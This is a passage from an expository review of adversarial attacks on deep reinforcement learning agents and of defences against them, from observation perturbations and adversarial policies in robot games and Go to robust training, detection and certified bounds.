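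Pattanaik and colleagues also retrained agents under attack to prepare them for changes in the physics of the task. They then varied properties such as the mass of the cart and the length of the pole. Across a wide range of settings, the retrained agents earned more reward than agents given the same number of steps of ordinary training.

### Opponents that never touch the input

All these attacks require the attacker to alter the agent's observations directly. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) objected that real attackers can seldom do that. A driver can influence another car's camera image by moving their own car, but can't add noise to chosen pixels. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data, but can't alter anyone else's orders. Gleave told MIT Technology Review that breaking a system with a small amount of noise "doesn't seem realistic".

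Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2017 paper, had by then co-written a similar criticism of research on image classifiers, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). He and his colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. They were criticising papers that propose defences in the name of security, and accepted that there may be other reasons to study small perturbations.

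Gleave and colleagues gave the attacker control of an opponent instead. The victims were simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps through self-play, in which agents learn by competing against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and used PPO to train an opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. The attacker could run unlimited games against the victim but had no access to its weights. Because the victim was frozen, it could be treated as part of the environment, which made finding an adversarial policy an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

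Slides for a talk that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues gave under the same title list win rates for one match-up in each game:

| Game | Ordinary opponent wins | Adversarial opponent wins | What the adversary does |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass (block a runner) | 47% | 86% | Lies on the ground |
| Kick and Defend (save a penalty) | 80% | 93% | Never stands up |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | Kneels in the centre |

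In You Shall Not Pass, the runner falls over without the adversary touching it. The method was less reliable in sumo, where the adversary can't lie down because a fallen wrestler loses. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling adversary, but two others did better against it than against ordinary opponents.

The victims' unfamiliarity with such odd behavior wasn't enough to explain their losses in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. Gleave and colleagues paired the victims with opponents that moved at random or not at all, and these opponents won less than 1% of the time in those two games. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50% of the time, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the result there.

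In the most telling test, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in its observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then did worse against an ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but its own win rate against the adversary rose from 14% to 99%. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. The attack closely resembles the 2017 one, but uses body movements instead of edited pixels.

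The adversaries did much worse when the sumo wrestlers were four-legged robots instead of humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of their input, and the four-legged opponent controlled 15 of the numbers in the victim's input, compared with 24 for the humanoid. This fits the older argument that many small changes add up. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, which could also explain the result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

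As a defence, Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against a mixture of the adversary and the ordinary blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%, while the ordinary blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. They then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and found a new adversary that won at least as often as the old one. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first had won without contact. They took this as a sign that the runner had become harder to confuse. All the evidence came from one family of robot games and from victims trained by self-play, although researchers later found adversarial policies against Go programs too.

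### The case for direct access

In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Gleave wrote that the low-level access assumed in earlier work is "rarely possible". That is convincing for strangers on the road, but less so for someone who has broken into the link between a camera and the network. An intruder who can't also reach the controls can influence the agent only by editing frames, and the 2017 attack describes that situation well. Keeping the changes small then matters only if a person or a program inspects the images. Huang and colleagues don't document any such intrusion, so this argument supports treating the attack as possible, but not as common.

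The attack Huang and colleagues suggest, using paint on the road, would not require direct access. The idea is based on work in which adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. The OpenAI post shows one such photograph, of a washer that the classifier labels a safe. A moving car is a harder target than a classifier given a photograph, because the car's view of the paint changes from frame to frame and depends on its own steering.

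Boloor, He and colleagues tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019). They painted one or two black lines on the road and searched for the position, angle and spacing that pulled the steering furthest off course over all the frames in which the lines were visible. They attacked two driving networks, one that imitated human drivers and one trained with A3C. Some patterns made both networks commit infractions such as leaving the lane. Right turns were the most dangerous, and driving straight was fairly safe.

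So paint can mislead a driving policy, at least in simulation, but this attack differs from the one in 2017. Boloor and colleagues rejected gradient methods because those change pixels all over the image, which is impossible with paint. They searched through simple shapes instead, and any human driver could see the resulting lines. Their examination of the imitation network showed that it treated the lines partly as a barrier it had encountered on left turns. The fake ball in Pong is a closer precedent than the invisible pattern.

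The better argument for direct access holds even without an attacker, because an agent that withstands every change to its input up to size $\epsilon$ also withstands sensor noise and other accidents within that limit. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* uses this kind of worst-case performance as its measure of robustness, and Gleave, despite his doubts about pixel attacks, recommended testing safety-critical policies by attacking them. FGSM is a weak test for that purpose because, although the failures it finds are real, an agent that survives it may still be fragile. The RoadRunner agent, which usually scored 46,278 points, scored 17,012 under the original attack and zero against an attacker that had learned to plan ahead, with the same limit on each pixel.

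## Theory, defences and tests of robustness, 2020 to 2026

Huang and colleagues had suggested that future work could defend agents by training them on perturbed inputs or by detecting such inputs during play. Behzadan and Munir tried the first defence later in 2017, by mixing perturbed frames into the stored experience that a DQN learns from. Their Pong agent still lost under attack, but its score rose from −21, the lowest possible, to −5.

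Even this modest gain disappeared under a stronger attack. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained DQN agents on four Atari games with half of the frames under attack. They tested the agents against an attack that takes ten gradient steps and can change each pixel by up to one grey level ($\epsilon = 1/255$, about 0.004). The Pong agent scored −21 again, and its score without an attack fell from 21 to 10. The same defence did even more harm to a simulated hopping robot trained with PPO. Without the defence, the robot earned a reward of 3,168 when it was not attacked and 733 under the worst of five attacks. Training under attack half the time reduced these rewards to 174 and 42.

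Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* that training on perturbed images works better for classifiers than for agents. A classifier's training data supply the right label for every perturbed image, while an agent has to work out from its score which moves were good. If an attack is strong enough to make the agent lose every point, the score no longer separates good moves from bad ones. They add that some attacks make a task impossible even for an agent that has fully adapted to them.

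### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

Zhang and colleagues thought that researchers had borrowed defences from image classification without a theory of what an attacked agent faces. They extended the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards, probabilities of moving between states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Their state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) adds a set $B(s)$ for each true state $s$, containing every observation the adversary may show the agent in place of $s$. The adversary picks $\nu(s)$ from this set and the agent draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the environment continues from $s$. In the Pong attack, $B(s)$ contains every frame within $\epsilon$ of the real one, and altering the frame does not move the ball in the game.

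If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. From the adversary's side, the agent is just another part of the environment. The adversary's action is the observation $\hat{s}$ that it shows, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the next state follows the probabilities

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

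The attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, so an optimal attack exists and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it. FGSM, by contrast, computes each perturbation without accounting for what happens after the current frame.

The defender's problem is harder, as a three-state example from the paper shows. In state 1, action 2 earns a point and leads to state 2. In states 2 and 3, action 1 earns a point and moves the agent to the other of these two states. Every other action earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal policy earns a discounted total of 100 from any state. An adversary that can show the agent any state shows state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. The optimal policy then always picks the wrong action and earns nothing. A policy that ignores its input and picks either action with equal probability earns 50 on average from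 every state, whether or not it is attacked.

The example also shows why there may be no optimal policy in the usual sense, one that uses only the current observation and does at least as well as every other policy from every state. To earn 100 from state 2 under attack, an agent must choose action 1 whatever it observes. But an agent that always chooses action 1 earns nothing if it starts in state 1, because it never leaves, so it does worse there than the coin-tosser. The defender therefore has to decide which starting states matter more.

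### From a bound on lost return to a penalty

Since they could not solve for a best policy in general, Zhang and colleagues looked for a limit on how much an attack can cost. They proved that the loss in value from any state is at most

$$\alpha \,\max_{s}\,\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|.$$

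$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions, and $\max |R|$ is the largest absolute reward possible in one step. An agent whose action probabilities change little under small perturbations therefore can't lose much reward.

The bound is a very weak guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, but no agent can lose more than 100 in total discounted reward. The bound is therefore informative only when perturbations shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. In practice, it is useful as a guide to what to penalise during training.

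For a DQN agent, the distance is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it changes. Such a jump gives training no slope to follow, so the penalty for DQN uses the Q-values instead:

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)}\, \max_{a \neq a^*}\, Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*),\; -c \Big\}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the top action on the true frame. Training pushes the Q-values apart until the value of $a^*$ exceeds that of every alternative by at least $c$ on every frame the adversary could show. Training on perturbed inputs worked in this altered form. The agent plays on clean frames and the perturbations affect only the penalty, so its score still reflects which moves are good.

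One version of the method searches for the worst $\hat{s}$ with a gradient attack during training, but the attack may miss it. The other calculates bounds on the Q-values that hold for every allowed frame. Each cell in the table gives the score without an attack and then the score under the ten-step attack at $\epsilon = 1/255$, averaged over 50 episodes.

| Game | Plain DQN | Trained on attacked frames | Penalty using an attack | Penalty using bounds |
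|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 34 → 24 | 30 → 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

In RoadRunner, the fourth game, the score of the agent trained on attacked frames fell from 22,944 to 14 under attack, while the agent trained with bounds scored about 44,700 with or without the attack. A 50-step attack did no further damage to the agents trained with bounds. Training with bounds reduced unattacked performance by about 12% in Freeway and 6% in BankHeist. These results are for a change of one grey level, the only size that Zhang and colleagues tested on Atari.

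### Attackers that learn

Results for a simulated walking robot in the same paper show how misleading a weak test can be. The robot, trained with ordinary PPO, scored 4,620 without an attack. Every attack on it used an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 on normalised sensor readings. A gradient attack guided by the value estimate from the robot's own training lowered the score to 4,589, a loss of less than 1%. Zhang and colleagues then learned a new estimate of the value of each action by watching the robot act. An attack that followed the gradient of this new estimate lowered the score to 914.

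In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, as the theory suggests. The earlier attack had made two simulated running robots stop moving, which cut their reward to less than a tenth of normal. The learned adversary made them run backwards, which earned them a large negative reward. It also lowered the reward of agents trained with the 2020 penalty. The attacker must be able to change the victim's observations and play many episodes against it, but does not need access to its weights.

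A learned adversary for Atari has to choose thousands of pixel values at every step, which makes learning slow. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* avoids this by splitting the attack into two steps. According to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), a learned policy picks the action that would hurt the victim most in the long run, and a targeted version of FGSM then looks for a perturbation that makes the victim take that action. This was the planning attacker that left the RoadRunner agent with no points, so FGSM was good enough for computing the perturbation once the learned policy had chosen the target action.

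*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid world to show why the original goal of pushing the agent off its preferred move can fail. The route to the reward and the route to the worst outcome share a square, and both leave it by the same move. An attacker who pushes the agent off its preferred move at every step therefore also keeps it from reaching the worst outcome. The paper's attack first trains a policy to earn as little reward as possible, then perturbs the victim's observations so that the victim imitates that policy.

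An evaluation that uses only FGSM therefore can't show that an agent is robust. A learned attacker doesn't fully solve the problem, because its strength depends on its training settings. Andam and colleagues found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often produce a weak one against another. A researcher who tries only a few settings may conclude that an agent is robust when the attacker was badly tuned. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200.

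Policies that don't use neural networks can have the same weakness. The 2021 paper includes an agent that crosses a small grid using a table of the best move in each square. An adversary that can report a neighbouring square instead of the true one repeatedly makes the agent walk into a trap. A smoother network would not help, because the table has no approximation error. Memory may help, since past observations and actions carry information about where the agent really is. Zhang and colleagues found that agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could be more robust.

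### Adversarial policies against Go programs

Researchers working on adversarial policies, which attack through moves in a shared game, reached a similar result on much stronger victims. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. It lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo fails to defend in time. The attack does not alter KataGo's input, which shows the whole board correctly.

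Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on positions from such games, another that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a program built on a different type of network. Newly trained adversaries won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three programs. The defences often stopped the attack they had trained on, as the retrained runner of Gleave and colleagues had done in 2019, but the new adversaries found other attacks that worked. Most of these were variations on the same ring.

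### Training against adjustable attackers

Zhang and colleagues had also used their learned adversary for defence, training it and the agent in alternation. On some robot tasks this worked better than the penalty, and the two could be combined. But training a second agent roughly doubles the computation, and a strong adversary can still destroy the signal the agent learns from.

Schott and colleagues address the second problem by adjusting the strength of the attack to the situation. In their example, an agent can recover from a badly corrupted observation in open country, but the same corruption would make it fall while crossing a narrow bridge. They require that a fraction $\alpha$ of the return the agent could lose to the worst attack remain achievable. If the agent could earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then $\alpha = 0.6$ permits only attacks that leave at least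 $20 + 0.6 \times 80 = 68$ achievable. A second network estimates how much return would remain achievable at each attack strength. The attacker then draws a strength at random, usually one that satisfies the rule but occasionally a greater one.

They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with perturbations of up to 0.3 in Euclidean length for the rule and occasional ones of up to 0.5. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust at that strength but much less so at others. This contrasts with Kos and Song's preliminary finding that retraining at one size also protected against larger and smaller perturbations. Drawing the strength evenly from the whole range, whatever the situation, gave broader protection. Training against the adjustable attacker with $\alpha = 0.6$ gave better protection still at every size tested, and agents also kept more of their score when not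 under attack. The evidence comes from one task and three training runs per setting.

Advis, a method by Andam and colleagues, calculates how far a perturbation could push the agent's action probabilities, without training an adversary. It then applies importance sampling to episodes already played to estimate the reward the agent would have received with those worse probabilities. If the agent took an action with probability 0.5 and the worst case lowers that to 0.4, the step gets a weight of 0.8, and the weights multiply over the episode. The estimate therefore accounts for damage that builds up over many steps, which the 2020 penalty leaves out because it treats each state separately.

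The multiplication is also the method's main difficulty, because ten steps at 0.8 leave a weight of 0.11 and a hundred leave almost nothing. Andam and colleagues limit this shrinkage by working with short stretches of play and by raising $\epsilon$ gradually during training. Against the large population of learned attackers, Advis had better worst-case returns on simulated robots than earlier methods, including the 2020 penalty and the method of Oikarinen and colleagues. This test was more demanding than the ones those earlier methods faced when they first appeared.

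### Detecting and filtering perturbed inputs

The second defence that Huang and colleagues suggested has performed worse, at least in its simple forms. The June 2026 benchmark by Mohan and colleagues covers 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence on two tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a motorway. The observations are lists of 8 and 25 numbers, not images. The score is the average return over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without attack or defence, so 1 means no loss.

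Their detector compares each observation with recent ones and replaces any suspicious one with the last it accepted. A DQN agent on LunarLander scored 0.79 under FGSM with no defence and −2.02 with the detector. Its score with the detector was almost identical under the two other attacks, so the detector, rather than the attack, must be causing most of the loss. A landing spacecraft's readings change quickly even without an attack, and a detector that mistakes these changes for tampering leaves the agent acting on old data. In the motorway task, attacks hardly affected an agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions, but the detector cut its score from 1.00 to 0.15.

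Mohan and colleagues recommend temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations. It raised the SAC agent's score on LunarLander from 0.59 to 0.75 under a ten-step gradient attack. But it raised the DQN agent's score by only about 0.01 under FGSM and cut the SAC agent's score on the motorway from 1.00 to 0.54, so it isn't a safe default. The attacks may also be weaker than they could be. FGSM harmed the DQN agent more than the ten-step attack did, though the ten-step attack should be at least as strong. Each of the ten steps is a tenth of $\epsilon$, so an input value changes by the full $\epsilon$ only if every step pushes it the same way.

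### Agents that carry a memory

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to a newer kind of agent that learns a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will develop. They attacked four versions of one such agent, Dreamer, which compresses each camera image into an internal state, updates that state over time and trains largely on futures the model predicts. The benchmark has 20 simulated robot tasks, and the attacker knows the agent's weights.

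The memory makes the timing of an attack matter in a new way. One experiment on four tasks used perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.12. These are presumably on the usual brightness scale, where 0.12 is about 30 grey levels, far larger than any perturbation in the 2017 paper. The table gives Dreamer's average score, as a fraction of the maximum, under an attack that makes the agent's observations conflict with its world model's predictions.

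| Frames attacked | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.59 |
| First half of the episode | 0.75 |
| Second half | 0.80 |
| Every second frame | 0.80 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 |
| All, with random noise instead | 0.91 |

Early attacks do more harm than late ones, probably because the agent's internal state stays corrupted after the attack ends and more of the episode remains to be affected. Clean frames help the agent recover, and attacking one frame in four does very little harm. Kos and Song had found much the same in Pong when they attacked one frame in ten.

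The benchmark also compares five goals for the attacker. Lowering the agent's own estimate of future reward did the most damage in 32 of 80 pairings of agent and task, and making its actions more random did the most in 28. Pushing its action probabilities away from their normal values, the goal closest to the 2017 objective, did the most in only 12. The ranking may understate how effective this last goal can be, because the normal and attacked probabilities are the same on the unaltered frame, so the objective's gradient there is zero and gives a one-step attack almost no direction. Zhang and colleagues noted this problem with their own penalty in 2020. Huang and colleagues avoided it by measuring the distance from a single action.

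Perturbations computed on one Dreamer version also harmed the others. On one arm-reaching task, perturbations from the most effective source left the three other agents with an average score of about 0.24 across perturbation sizes up to 0.16. Filtering the images, for example by JPEG compression, recovered part of the lost performance when the attacker didn't know about the filter, but much of that benefit disappeared when the attacker took the filter into account. The 2026 benchmark by Mohan and colleagues doesn't include this harder test.

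### Guarantees that hold against any attack

Certificates are proofs of robustness, so they don't depend on how strong the tester's attack was. The simplest kind covers one action at a time. Using the bounds from their 2020 penalty, Zhang and colleagues proved that no perturbation of up to one grey level per pixel would have changed any of their agent's actions in the test games of Pong and Freeway. They proved the same for 98% of its actions in BankHeist but only 48% in RoadRunner, though the agent still scored well there under attack.

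Other methods guarantee a minimum return for the whole episode. They add random noise to every observation before the agent acts. An attack then only shifts a cloud of possible observations, and the shifted cloud overlaps the original. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) use the fact that, for noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total variation distance between the clouds is at most

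$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the agent and the game respond in the same way to the same noisy observation, the distribution of returns can't shift by more than this.

The LunarLander experiments used $\sigma = 0.05$. The formula gives 0.38 at $\epsilon = 0.05$ but 0.95 at $\epsilon = 0.2$, where the attack might have ruined 95% of episodes, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing. More noise would strengthen the certificate, but it would also make the agent play worse.

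The budget $\epsilon$ also covers the whole episode, and the calculation assumes that the attacker uses all of it on the first observation. Huang and colleagues gave their attacker a new budget at every decision. Their limit of 0.001 per pixel allows a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 0.168 per decision, or about 5.3 over 1,000 decisions. A certificate for a small total budget therefore doesn't cover an attack like theirs.

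Li and colleagues also raised the guaranteed minimum return by training agents to avoid variable returns as well as low ones. This helped most at larger perturbation sizes, and only up to a point. When the task is to decide when to repair a machine, a cautious agent repairs earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of the machine's condition is less likely to change its decision. An agent that is too cautious makes unnecessary repairs, which lowers its guaranteed return again.
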